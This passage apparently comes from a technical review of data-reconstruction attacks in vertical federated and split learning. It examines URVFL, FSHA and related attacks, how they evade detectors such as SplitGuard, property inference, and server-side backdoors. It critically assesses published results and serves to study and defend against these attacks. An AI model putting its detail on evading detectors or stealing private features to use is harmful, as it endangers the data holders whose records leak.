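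Pretraining pushes the encoder to keep as much detail as possible, so the attack may come close to this favourable case. If it does, the flaw in the published claim matters less than the table suggests, but the claim still needs the added condition. Yao and colleagues do not test whether the missing term affects their results. In Hou and colleagues' image experiments, Zhou and colleagues' method did considerably worse than the two-term version. On CIFAR-10, it scored 69.3 and the two-term version scored 40.5 on a measure of how far the generated images in each class were from real ones, where lower is better. The generators in those experiments were given the class, so the gap could be smaller in VFL.

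Yao and colleagues' comparison with FSHA also needs a correction. They contrast the DAC with a plain discriminator, which they say minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That result, from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), holds for a generator that minimises log(1 − D), as FSHA's victim does in the logarithmic version. URVFL's fooling term has the form −log D. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that, with the best discriminator held fixed, the gradient of this form is that of KL(q‖p) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The change of divergence therefore comes from the form of the loss and would happen without any labels. The labels add the y in the joint distribution. In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues say more cautiously that the DAC minimises the distance of the joint distribution, without naming a divergence.

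In the earlier example with D(h) = σ(h − 2) and h = 1, the −log form also gives a gradient larger in magnitude, −0.73 compared with −0.27 from FSHA's loss. The difference grows as the discriminator becomes more certain, so the bank's model keeps updating when FSHA's logarithmic loss would barely change it. However, according to *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, updates can become very unstable when the discriminator is only a noisy approximation of the best one.

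*Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that the difference between those two divergences equals 2 · KL(m‖p), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are the same. The fooling term therefore contributes no gradient once the distributions match, but the classification term still does unless the embeddings carry no information about the class. With an ideal DAC and a perfect match, the bank would receive only the gradient of a classifier.

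### Why the labels should also improve the match

In the four-customer example, C and D filed claims, but the mirrored model gave them embeddings that the target encoder gives to people without claims. FSHA's discriminator cannot detect this because it does not use the labels.

The fooling term is equally unhelpful with the DAC, because each embedding is as common in one source as in the other. But the best DAC would give D's embedding a probability of ½ for "real, no claim", ½ for "fake, claim" and zero for "real, claim", which would make D's loss infinite. If the DAC had learned a probability of 0.01 instead of zero, the loss would be 4.6, compared with 0.69 under the correct model. The DAC therefore penalises the mirrored model, but this does not guarantee that training will move from that model to the correct one.

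The strength of the penalty depends on how closely the labels follow the private features. If 60% of high spenders and 40% of low spenders file claims, the average classification term is 0.67 under the correct model and 0.75 under the mirrored one. Noise in training could easily hide this difference. The labels also cannot be used to detect a swap of A and B, because neither filed a claim.

Zhou and colleagues describe another advantage, which also applies before the distributions match. When the only goal is to look real, the gradient pushes towards all the real classes at once, in proportion to their current probabilities, and this average may lead to none of them. In the table of gradients above, the fooling term pushes twice as hard towards 1⁺ as towards 2⁺, even for a customer whose label is 2. Adding the classification term makes the total push strongly towards 2⁺ and slightly away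 from 1⁺. However, Zhou and colleagues also found that GANs with class labels assigned in advance tended to produce too little variety within each class.

### Evidence from the embeddings

Yao and colleagues isolated the effect of the DAC by comparing it with a plain discriminator on a two-class credit dataset and on MNIST, which has ten classes. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a flat map. With the DAC, the victims' embeddings resembled the target encoder's more closely, and the average cosine distance between the two was smaller.

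They also report cosine distances for the complete attacks. The table combines the conference paper's numbers for images with those from an earlier preprint, *Leveraging Label Information for Stealthy Data Stealing in Vertical Federated Learning*, which called the attack DMAVFL.

| Dataset | Version | FSHA | URVFL | URVFL_sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Preprint | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| RT_IOT2022 (network traffic) | Preprint | 0.493 | 0.083 | 0.103 |
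| MNIST | Preprint | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| MNIST | Conference | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10 | Preprint | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conference | 0.161 | 0.130 | 0.068 |
| TinyImageNet | Conference | 0.306 | 0.214 | 0.243 |

URVFL's embeddings were closer to the target than FSHA's in every row, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. On MNIST, URVFL's distance was the same in the preprint and the conference version, while FSHA's more than doubled in the conference version, so much of the apparent gain there comes from a worse result for the older attack. The preprint shows almost no gain on the credit data. A small gain there would fit the argument about labels, since the dataset has only two classes and 77% of the records belong to one of them.

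Besides using a different discriminator from FSHA, URVFL trains the target encoder before the attack and then freezes it, while FSHA trains it during the attack. URVFL_sync also trains the encoder during the attack, so it is the fairer comparison with FSHA. URVFL_sync was clearly closer to the target than FSHA on network traffic, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but slightly further away on the credit data and MNIST in the preprint.

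The results for mean squared error between the embeddings are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the conference paper reports an error of 0.57 for URVFL and 0.47 for FSHA, so URVFL's embeddings matched less closely in value despite matching better in direction. Yao and colleagues argue that cosine distance better indicates whether the distributions are alike. They also found that URVFL's distances on CIFAR-10 fell quickly and then steadily during training, while FSHA's fluctuated.

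In the main experiments, the attacker's target encoder also had the same design as the victims' bottom models, an advantage that the threat model does not guarantee. When Yao and colleagues used an encoder of dense layers against victims with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, URVFL's cosine distance rose from 0.13 to 0.63, even though the attack uses labels. The distance stayed between 0.11 and 0.16 with convolutional encoders that were shallower or deeper than the victims' models.

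## How much private data does the disguised attack recover?

In the published experiments, URVFL reconstructs images at least as accurately as FSHA, so the attacker loses no accuracy by disguising the attack. The results are much weaker on tables of numbers, the kind of data a bank holds. On one of the two tables, the reported error is higher than an attacker should get by always guessing the average.

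Yao and colleagues used five datasets. They split the features equally between the attacker and a single victim, set aside auxiliary records equal to about a tenth of the training set, and ran each experiment five times.

| Dataset | Training records | Auxiliary records | Attacker's features | Victim's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (card customers in Taiwan) | 19,091 | 1,909 | 11 | 12 |
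| RT_IOT2022 (network traffic) | 89,920 | 8,573 | 41 | 42 |
| MNIST | 54,546 | 5,454 | 392 | 392 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,455 | 4,545 | 512 | 512 |
| TinyImageNet | 72,728 | 7,272 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

In the image datasets, a feature is a pixel, and each pixel in CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet has three colour values. The auxiliary records come from the same dataset as the victim's, so they are probably a closer match than an insurer could obtain for a bank's customers.

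### Errors without a detector

The next table gives the average reconstruction error when the victim runs no detector. It includes SDAR, the passive attack by Zhu and colleagues. An attacker using SDAR trains the agreed model honestly. It also trains a copy of the victim's bottom model on the auxiliary data, guided by the top model, and a decoder that inverts the copy. Two discriminators check that the copy's embeddings and the decoded records look realistic.

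| Dataset | AGN | SDAR (passive) | FSHA | URVFL | URVFL_sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.9656 | 0.5327 | 0.5032 | 0.4191 | 0.4722 |
| RT_IOT2022 | 2.2311 | 1.6084 | 1.5773 | 1.3821 | 1.3277 |
| MNIST | 0.4801 | 0.0839 | 0.0536 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4413 | 0.3067 | 0.0317 | 0.0302 | 0.0176 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.3786 | 0.1363 | 0.1025 | 0.0699 | 0.0704 |

Yao and colleagues scaled pixels to lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible difference is 2 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(4 / MSE). URVFL's MSE of 0.0302 on CIFAR-10 gives a PSNR of 21.2 decibels, close to the 21.07 in the paper. A typical colour value is off by about 0.17, or 9% of the full range, which is about 22 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An error of this size leaves most objects recognisable but loses fine detail.

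The structural similarity of URVFL's reconstructions was 0.94 on MNIST, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet pictures are at the limit of recognisability, since He and colleagues considered anything below 0.3 unrecognisable. FSHA scored 0.22 on TinyImageNet.

URVFL_sync's result on CIFAR-10 is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper reports an error of 0.0176, with a spread of ±0.0139 across runs, and a PSNR of 26.24 decibels, with a spread of only 0.003. But an error of 0.0176 converts to a PSNR of 23.6 decibels, and errors that varied so much could not produce an almost constant PSNR, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

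The paper is also inconsistent about TinyImageNet. The text gives URVFL_sync's error as 0.0699, but the results table lists that figure for URVFL and 0.0704 for URVFL_sync. The same sentence in the text combines URVFL_sync's PSNR and structural similarity with URVFL's cosine distance. The mix-up doesn't affect any conclusion, because the two errors differ by far less than URVFL's spread of 0.0055.

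URVFL's advantage over FSHA depends heavily on the dataset. Its error was 75% lower than FSHA's on MNIST, 32% lower on TinyImageNet and 17% lower on Credit. On CIFAR-10 it was 5% lower, well within the variation between FSHA's runs. URVFL_sync's error on CIFAR-10 was 44% lower than FSHA's, but that difference of 0.0141 is about as large as the variation between URVFL_sync's runs. Five runs are too few to show that the disguised attack recovers more from CIFAR-10 than FSHA does, though they suggest that it recovers no less.

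AGN did worse on both image datasets than an attacker who submitted a uniform grey picture every time. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the scale used here, so that attacker's mean squared error would be about 0.25. The same calculation gives about 0.38 for MNIST.

This does not necessarily contradict AGN's better results in earlier tests. Those tests gave the discriminator about ten times as many real images and, on CIFAR-10, used a victim model with a single dense layer. AGN may need more data and a simpler victim model than an attacker can count on.

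### Could a passive attacker do as well?

SDAR also did worse than a grey picture on CIFAR-10. The cosine distance between its copy's embeddings and the victim's averaged 1.22 (a right angle is 1). The copy had evidently failed to learn the victim's encoding, so this result is weak evidence of how well a passive attack can work. Yao and colleagues also ran three other honest-but-curious attacks, and none came close to FSHA on any image dataset.

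On Credit, however, SDAR's error was 0.5327, compared with 0.5032 for FSHA and 0.4191 for URVFL. If guessing the average gives an error of 1, SDAR, which is passive, removed 47% of that error and URVFL removed 58%. A bank with similar data would therefore leak much of the same information to an insurer that never sent a crafted gradient.

*UIFV* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports even better results for passive attacks. In one scenario, the attacker has auxiliary data but cannot choose inputs for the victim's model. As in SDAR, the attacker trains a copy of the victim's bottom model, guided by the top model, then trains a decoder on the copy. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 25.6 decibels and a structural similarity of 0.89. That similarity is higher than either version of URVFL achieved.

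The victim was much easier to attack, though. Its bottom model had two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, whereas URVFL's victim had three residual blocks, each with three convolutional layers. Passive attacks work less well against deeper models, so crafted gradients probably give the attacker the largest advantage there.

### The tables against a trivial guess

Yao and colleagues state that they standardised every feature in the two tables, so always guessing the mean should produce an error of about 1. They do not report this baseline, but it changes how their results should be interpreted.

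On Credit, URVFL's mean squared error of 0.4191 is clearly better than guessing. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.65 standard deviations. If customers' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, for example, the attacker would typically be wrong by 6.5 years instead of 10. But the average does not show how the error is distributed across the 12 private features. The attacker could be moderately wrong about all of them, or, much worse for the customers, it could recover seven exactly and learn nothing about the other five, which would give an error of 0.42.

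URVFL's error on RT_IOT2022 is 1.3821, which is worse than guessing, as is every other error in that row. Either none of the attacks recovered anything useful on average, or the scaling differed from what the paper describes.

The other results suggest a problem with the scaling. AGN and two of the honest-but-curious attacks work in different ways, yet all three had errors between 2.23 and 2.30 on RT_IOT2022. On Credit, the same three scored between 0.86 and 1.18, near the error expected from an attacker who has learned nothing. Guessing the average on RT_IOT2022 may therefore give an error of about 2.25, in which case URVFL removed nearly 40% of it. The error from guessing could be this high if a few extreme values fell among the target records but not among those used to set the scale. This is a guess, but publishing the error of a constant prediction would settle it.

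Yang and colleagues did compare their attack with random guessing, also on the Credit data. They counted a categorical value as recovered if it was exactly right, and a continuous one if it was within 0.2 of the true value on a scale from −1 to 1. The passive attack described above recovered 96.0% of values, while random guessing recovered 13.9%.

For continuous values, this comparison makes the attack look better than it is. A tolerance of 0.2 is a tenth of the range, and amounts of money tend to be unevenly distributed. Suppose the largest payment in a column is 800,000 and nearly all the others are below 20,000. The tolerance is then 80,000, so an attacker who always guessed 10,000 would be counted as correct almost every time, while random guesses spread over the whole range would usually miss. The 97.1% accuracy on categorical features is stronger evidence because the tolerance does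 not apply to them.

The victim in that experiment also sent an embedding of 100 numbers for about half of the dataset's 23 features. Zhu and colleagues criticised earlier tests for using such wide models. The 96.0% cannot be converted into a mean squared error, so we can't tell from it whether this attack recovers more than URVFL.

### Knowing the victim's architecture

Yao and colleagues also measured the reconstruction error for each of the target encoders they tried on CIFAR-10.

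| Target encoder | URVFL error | URVFL_sync error |
|---|---|---|
| Three dense layers | 0.2545 | 0.2362 |
| One residual block | 0.0561 | 0.0434 |
| Three residual blocks (same as the victim) | 0.0302 | 0.0176 |
| Five residual blocks | 0.0313 | 0.0366 |

The attacker needed the right type of network but not the exact number of layers. With dense layers, the error was about as large as for a uniform grey picture, so the attack essentially failed. With a single residual block, the error was 0.0561, which still corresponds to 18.5 decibels.

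Semenov and colleagues had seen FSHA fail in the reverse case, against dense clients. Adding labels to the attack has not removed its dependence on architecture. This dependence protects the victim only a little, because convolutional networks are an obvious guess for images and the active party in VFL often helps choose the network designs before training starts.

### Auxiliary data from another source

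Yao and colleagues tested mismatched auxiliary data by using Fashion-MNIST clothing images to attack MNIST digits and shrunken TinyImageNet pictures to attack CIFAR-10. The errors ranged from 0.1076 to 0.2311 on MNIST and from 0.1696 to 0.1906 on CIFAR-10. They describe this as significant leakage.

That description fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. The highest MNIST error is well below the 0.38 of a uniform grey picture, although it is about 17 times URVFL's error with matching data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's error was only a quarter to a third lower than a grey picture's. By the usual conversion from error, its best reconstructions had a PSNR of 13.7 decibels, compared with 21.2 for URVFL with matching data.

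Mismatched labels may have made the results worse. The DAC is designed for auxiliary and private records that share the same classes, but clothing and digits have none in common, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes while CIFAR-10 has 10. Yao and colleagues do not explain how they matched the labels. If they reused the class numbers, the crafted gradients would have pushed every picture of a 3 towards the embeddings of dresses, which are class 3 in Fashion-MNIST. FSHA avoids this problem, which may be why it worked despite mismatched classes in Pasquini and colleagues' test with STL-10.

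When the auxiliary data came from the right source, the error fell quickly until the auxiliary set was a tenth the size of the training set. It fell little after that, even when the two sets were the same size. On Credit, a tenth is 1,909 people whose complete records and labels the attacker already has.

An attacker who knows some of the victim's actual training records may need far fewer examples. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder on pairs of known images and the embeddings the victim had sent for them, without changing any gradients. On CIFAR-10, 8 known images gave a PSNR of 19.3 decibels and 64 gave 22.3. These figures again come from the shallow victim.

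### How much comes from the attacker's own features?

In another test, Yao and colleagues fixed 30% of the features as the target and varied the attacker's share from 0% to 70%. On Credit, URVFL's error fell from 0.8315 with no features to 0.5189 with 70%. (The target differs from that of the main experiment, so these errors are not directly comparable with 0.4191.)

The result at 0% deserves more attention than the paper gives it. With no features of its own, the attacker depends entirely on the victim's embeddings, and its error was only 17% below that of guessing the average. The attacker did better at 70%, but it also held extra columns, some of which may predict the private ones directly. For instance, a customer's bill in one month is a good predictor of the next month's bill.

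As with AGN's census results, there is no comparison with a model that predicts the private features from the attacker's own features alone. If that model's error were 0.55 at the 70% share, the crafted gradients would have gained the attacker very little. If it were 0.9, most of the recovery would have come from the victim.

For images, there is less reason for doubt, because FSHA's attacker held no part of the private pictures in the original split-learning experiments.

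### More victims, larger errors

Yao and colleagues also divided the private half of RT_IOT2022 equally among one to five victims.

| Victims | URVFL error | URVFL_sync error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3821 | 1.3277 |
| 2 | 1.5801 | 1.6447 |
| 3 | 1.5986 | 1.7597 |
| 4 | 1.6718 | 1.8660 |
| 5 | 1.9820 | 2.2635 |

The error rose with every added victim. If guessing the average has an error of about 2.25 here, URVFL_sync recovered nothing from five victims and URVFL recovered very little. If that error should be 1, both attacks had already failed with one victim. Either way, the test shows that dividing the data among more victims makes the attacks less accurate on this dataset, but it can't show whether five parties would be safe with data that the attacks reconstruct well, such as images. By contrast, AGN's accuracy on census data hardly changed with more victims.

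### A test by another research group

In *CausShield*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested defences against URVFL on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Their system had one active party and two passive ones, and the victims' models were the first six layers of a standard residual network. They do not report a run without a defence, so their results cannot confirm the error of 0.0302.

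The closest substitute is their test with the weakest noise added to the embeddings. In that test, URVFL's error was 0.021 on CIFAR-10, with a PSNR of 17.8 decibels and a structural similarity of 0.70. On ImageNet, the error was 0.013, the PSNR 19.0 decibels and the similarity 0.64. These PSNR values fit pixels between 0 and 1, so the errors have to be multiplied by four to compare them with the original experiments, which gives 0.084 for CIFAR-10 and 0.052 for ImageNet.

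Despite the noise, the attack recovered much of the images' structure, so URVFL's success on images does not depend on the original code and models. The structural similarity on CIFAR-10 was higher than the 0.59 that Yao and colleagues reported without any defence, although the error was almost three times as large. Jiang and colleagues count a defence against URVFL as successful if the error exceeds 0.025, or 0.1 on the original scale. By that standard, all the original image reconstructions by URVFL and URVFL_sync with matching auxiliary data are successful attacks, at least when the target encoder is convolutional. Jiang and colleagues did not test tabular data.

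## Does the disguised attack go unnoticed?

Yao and colleagues describe URVFL as undetectable in their paper's title, and it evaded SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer in their tests. However, they did not test SplitOut, and they found a statistical difference between URVFL's gradients and honest ones that a victim might be able to use to detect the attack.

### The test

Each victim ran a detector during training and stopped updating its bottom model after an alarm. With SplitGuard, the victim raised an alarm if the average of its last ten scores fell below 0.9. In earlier tests by Erdoğan and colleagues, the same rule caught FSHA in all 100 runs on every dataset. It never raised a false alarm on MNIST, but it raised one in 29% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100.

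Yao and colleagues found that Gradients Scrutinizer's scores were unstable and led to frequent misjudgments. They averaged these scores too, and raised the threshold from the 0.49 used by Fu and colleagues to 0.8. The higher threshold makes an alarm more likely, but with averaging, a single low score may not trigger one.

The average scores of URVFL and URVFL_sync stayed above both thresholds. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, some individual scores fell below the threshold early in training. An average can stay high despite a few low scores. For example, nine scores of 1 and one of 0.2 average 0.92. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early scores were low because the victims' embeddings were changing quickly.

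SplitGuard's original Fast rule, which reacts to a single low score, might have missed the low scores in this attack. They came within the first ten iterations, and Erdoğan and colleagues ignored the first 50 batches on CIFAR-10 because an untrained model behaves randomly. A victim who applied the rule without that delay might have stopped the attack when the scores appeared.

Yao and colleagues ran each experiment only five times, which also limits the result. A detector that catches 45% of attacks would still miss five in a row about 5% of the time. They plot the detection scores but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

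Both detectors need labels, which the victims in URVFL's own threat model do not have. SplitGuard fits this setting especially badly because the attacker knows the true labels and would immediately recognise a batch with random ones. The experiments must therefore have given the victims labels and made the attacker use whatever labels they sent. URVFL's success is more impressive in one respect, because it evaded victims who knew more than a real passive party would. But the disguise matters mainly against victims who have labels, because victims without them couldn't have used these detectors against FSHA either.

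Gradients Scrutinizer did not work on the Credit data, so URVFL's success there is not evidence that the attack is stealthy. Yao and colleagues blame the small number of features (23) and the unequal classes, which contain 77% and 23% of the customers. About 92% of the same-label pairs therefore come from the larger class, and the detector's average for such pairs mostly reflects that class. The classes in an insurer's claims data could easily be more unequal.

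### What detection cost FSHA

The table shows FSHA's reconstruction error with and without a detector, and URVFL's for comparison.

| Dataset | FSHA, no detector | FSHA, SplitGuard | FSHA, Gradients Scrutinizer | URVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.5032 | 0.7884 | Detector did not work | 0.4191 |
| RT_IOT2022 | 1.5773 | 1.6895 | 1.7442 | 1.3821 |
| MNIST | 0.0536 | 0.5158 | 0.2829 | 0.0132 |
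| CIFAR-10 | 0.0317 | 0.1765 | 0.1312 | 0.0302 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.1025 | 0.3110 | 0.4797 | 0.0699 |

On images, the alarms made FSHA much less accurate, but they didn't always come early enough to prevent a leak. FSHA's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.1312 under Gradients Scrutinizer, about half that of a uniform grey picture. The structural similarity was 0.31, just above the level that He and colleagues considered unrecognisable. In Fu and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, the similarity was only 0.09 when the alarm came. The averaging that Yao and colleagues added may have delayed the alarm, but the models also differed.

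On the network traffic data, detection raised FSHA's error by only 7% under SplitGuard and 11% under Gradients Scrutinizer. A late alarm could explain the small rise under Gradients Scrutinizer, where FSHA's scores started above the threshold. It does not explain the SplitGuard result, because FSHA's scores there were below the threshold throughout. Either a barely trained bottom model leaks almost as much of this data as a hijacked one, or FSHA recovered little of it in the first place.

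AGN also triggered alarms. Its SplitGuard scores on the two tabular datasets occasionally rose above 0.9 but averaged below it. Detection mattered little on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where AGN's reconstructions were already worse than a grey picture.

URVFL has only one column because the paper reports the same errors for it with and without a detector, to four decimal places. Separate runs would be unlikely to produce identical numbers. SplitGuard also changes the training slightly even when it raises no alarm, because the victims discard their updates from the test batches. Yao and colleagues probably measured the error once and assumed that a detector would not affect it unless it raised an alarm.

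### Why did a classification loss not hide FSHA?

An obvious way to disguise FSHA is to add the honest classification loss to the attacker's loss. Yao and colleagues tried this on MNIST with both FSHA and AGN, but SplitGuard's scores still fell below 0.9. Erdoğan and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when they averaged FSHA's loss with the classification loss. The scores were higher than for plain FSHA and tended to rise as the model learned to classify, but SplitGuard still detected the attack in every run.

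This makes URVFL's success puzzling, because the DAC's loss is also the sum of a fooling term and a classification term. Yao and colleagues say that FSHA and AGN are detectable because they ignore the labels. But using the labels is not enough to avoid detection, since the detector also caught the attacks with combined losses, which do use them.

The relative size of the two terms may matter. Suppose the classification gradient has a length of 0.1 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and these two gradients point in opposite directions. SplitGuard would measure a length difference of 0.9 and an angle of 180 degrees. The next table shows what happens when the attacker adds the same fooling gradient to both, at right angles to them.

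| Length of fooling gradient | Difference in length | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 180° |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 75° |
| 3 | 0.16 | 20° |

A large fooling gradient hides the effect of the labels, so the training looks hijacked. In the DAC, both terms come from the same softmax, which keeps their derivatives with respect to the logits on a similar scale. FSHA's discriminator and a separate classifier don't share a softmax. As the classifier improves, its gradients shrink, and the fooling gradient can dominate the sum.

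The two terms may also conflict less in the DAC. In the combined attack, the discriminator pulls embeddings towards the target distribution regardless of class, while a separate classifier pushes the classes apart. The DAC instead pulls each customer towards the part of the target distribution for that customer's class. The victim's model might then learn to separate the classes sooner, which would make its gradients react more strongly to random labels.

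These are only possible explanations, and no published experiment isolates them. Pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the evasion, because URVFL_sync also evaded both detectors, and it trains its target encoder during the attack, as FSHA does. Yao and colleagues compared the DAC with a plain discriminator, but they measured how closely the embeddings matched, not how the detectors scored the gradients. To isolate the explanations, they would need to compare the DAC with a discriminator and a separate classifier, using the same networks and several weightings of the two losses.

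Erdoğan and colleagues varied the weighting, but only to see how it affected the reconstructions. When FSHA's loss made up 1% of the total, the images looked random. They saw no clear difference between the images at 50% and those from the full attack.

### The lengths of the gradients

Yao and colleagues also looked for a way to detect their own attack, URVFL. They measured the lengths of the gradients returned for the embeddings on every dataset except MNIST. On each one, the lengths of URVFL's gradients were distributed differently from those of honest gradients.

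| Data | Honest training | URVFL |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and RT_IOT2022 | Concentrated at low values | More spread out, higher on average |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | More spread out, higher on average | Concentrated, lower on average |

They attribute the reversal to differences in the data and model architectures. Whatever the cause, a victim needs to know what gradients from an honest party would look like in its own system, because looking for unusually long ones isn't enough.

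Yao and colleagues propose that the victim first collect complete public training data and train a model on its own computer for several hundred iterations. It would record the lengths of the gradients during this honest training, then compare them with the lengths of the gradients it receives in the real system. If the two distributions differ substantially, it would stop updating its bottom model.

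Unlike SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut, this test doesn't require the bank to know its own customers' labels, which is an important advantage. But the simulation still needs labelled records with both the bank's and the insurer's kinds of features, which is essentially the auxiliary dataset that the attacker needs. The bank must also know what the model predicts and build a realistic substitute for the top model.

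An inaccurate substitute could easily cause a false alarm. Honest gradients become ten times as long if the insurer multiplies its loss by ten, and one hundredth as long if it averages the loss over a batch of 100 customers instead of summing it. They also tend to shrink as predictions improve, so a few hundred iterations may not show what to expect later. An attacker who expected the test could rescale its gradients to the right average length, although the shape of the distribution would be harder to imitate.

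Yao and colleagues do not specify a threshold or report how often the test would catch URVFL or wrongly flag an honest party. Their measurements show that the difference exists, but not that a victim could detect it reliably.

### SplitOut and newer detectors

The URVFL paper claims to evade all existing detection methods, but it does not mention SplitOut, which came out in 2023. The omission is serious because SplitOut compares the gradients with examples from honest training, rather than looking specifically for a missing dependence on labels. The differences in length that Yao and colleagues found could therefore affect whether it detects the attack.

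There is also a precedent for an attack that evades one detector but not another. Fu and colleagues designed SplitSpy to recognise SplitGuard's test batches. The server trains a legitimate model alongside the malicious one and uses the legitimate model's prediction errors to identify records with false labels. It can then return gradients for those records that pass SplitGuard's check. When Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitOut against SplitSpy, SplitOut detected the attack in all 100 runs on each of four datasets.

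SplitOut would not necessarily catch URVFL. On tabular data, URVFL's gradients are longer and more scattered than honest ones, so they might well look like outliers. On images, however, they are shorter and closer together than honest ones, so they could lie in the middle of the honest reference set, where SplitOut is least likely to flag them. In the earlier example with reference gradients of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a new gradient of 1.5 would have an outlier factor of 0.67, below the value of 1 expected for an ordinary point.

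The comparison is uncertain because Yao and colleagues measured the gradients returned for the embeddings, while SplitOut examines the gradients of the client's weights. SplitOut also depends on the gradients' direction, which the published lengths don't show. Erdoğan and colleagues hope that SplitOut will catch unknown attacks, but caution that it may be less effective against attacks that work differently from FSHA.

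More recent detectors address different attacks, so they do not show whether the disguised attack goes unnoticed. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a detector for horizontal federated learning that checks the parameters a server sends out for suspicious changes before the client trains on them. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes monitoring the loss and gradients during the client's local training, on the grounds that a manipulated model behaves differently from the one the client trained before. In both cases, the client can examine a complete model, which a bank in VFL cannot do. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a newer detector against URVFL.

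### Would the predictions give it away?

Poor predictions from the joint model could also reveal the attack. During URVFL, the DAC replaces the top model, so the insurer no longer trains the network meant to make those predictions. Yao and colleagues do not report the joint model's accuracy under attack, only under honest training, where it reaches 99.11% on MNIST without any defence.

A legitimate top model trained alongside the attack might still predict well, because URVFL trains the bank's embeddings to separate the classes and the insurer can add its own features. But the bank's bottom model would no longer be learning from the legitimate model's errors, so the predictions could be worse than after honest training. The bank would notice any drop in accuracy only if it saw the predictions and knew how accurate they should be.

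## Can the same control reveal a property or plant a backdoor?

An attacker that controls a victim's training objective can do more than reconstruct private data. An insurer may want only one fact about each of the bank's customers, such as whether they gamble. A server in split learning may try to plant a backdoor, so that the finished model makes a particular mistake when the attacker triggers it. Researchers have used this control to extract a single property from photographs of faces, but they disagree about how well a server can plant a backdoor.

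### One attribute instead of the whole record

Pasquini and colleagues turned FSHA into a property inference attack by changing what the target encoder learns. The attacker replaces the decoder with a classifier C, which estimates the probability that a record has the attribute. It trains the target encoder e and the classifier together on its auxiliary records, using binary cross-entropy in place of the reconstruction loss:

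L_C = −a′ log C(e(x′)) − (1 − a′) log(1 − C(e(x′)))

Here a′ is 1 if the record x′ has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The discriminator and the crafted gradients work as before. Once the victim's embeddings resemble the target encoder's, the attacker computes C(f(x)) for each private record.

The classifier is a single dense layer, so it can only separate the embeddings with a flat boundary. The target encoder must therefore put people with the attribute on one side and everyone else on the other, which makes the attribute easy to infer from the embeddings.

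The experiments used several combinations of private and auxiliary data to test whether an attacker could infer if a face in CelebA or UTKFace was labelled as a man or a woman. Every attack exceeded 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than a full reconstruction needs. Always guessing "woman" would be only about 58% accurate on CelebA.

This attack needs auxiliary records labelled with the attribute. If the attribute is one of the bank's own columns, the insurer's auxiliary records already contain it. If the bank's data only imply the attribute, such as a pregnancy, the insurer would have to find labels elsewhere. But a narrow embedding offers the bank little protection, because one number can encode a yes or a no.

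The attack also shares FSHA's weakness of matching distributions instead of records. Suppose 30% of the customers are self-employed, and the target encoder gives them an embedding of 1 and everyone else −1. The discriminator's loss would be the same if the bank's model gave 1 to a different 30%, such as those who rent their homes. The accuracy on faces shows that the victim's model learned the right division there, but gender is an obvious difference between portraits. Pasquini and colleagues say the attack extends to any attribute, and they add an example with several classes. A less visible attribute in a bank's records would be a harder test.

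### What a backdoor requires

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger. The trigger might be a small white square that makes an image classifier label a cat as a dog. Researchers report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the chosen output, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

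The insurer can already change any prediction through the top model, so backdoors matter more in split learning, where clients may use the finished model without the server that helped train it. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) describes a trusted third party that stores both halves of the model so that clients can do this. In HASSLE and the attacks that *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) is designed to stop, the roles are reversed, and a party that holds only features manipulates the top model.

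A server cannot put triggers into the client's data, so it must teach the client's model to recognize them another way. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a method based on FSHA. The server trains a shadow model as the target encoder, using auxiliary records, some of which contain the trigger. One classifier uses the shadow model's embeddings to perform the original task, and another uses them to tell triggered records from clean ones, so the shadow model learns to encode the trigger distinctly. The server then uses a discriminator to pull the client's embeddings towards the shadow model's, aiming to make the client's model encode the trigger in the same way.

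Planting a backdoor is difficult because the client's training data contain no triggers. Suppose the one-weight model from earlier gains a second input t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so that h = wx + vt. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is g · t. Because t is 0 for every training record, that gradient is always 0, and no crafted g can change v.

The backdoor can therefore transfer only if the trigger passes through weights that ordinary inputs also use. This happens in a convolutional layer, because a filter that responds to the edge of a digit also responds to the edge of a white square. In tabular data, an unusual combination of ordinary values might work as a trigger, but a category that no customer belongs to would not.

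The server may also be able to plant a backdoor in the complete model without steering the client's half. The weight v keeps its random starting value, so the trigger may still leave a trace in the embedding. If it does, the server can train its own layers to react to that trace.

### Where the attack mostly failed

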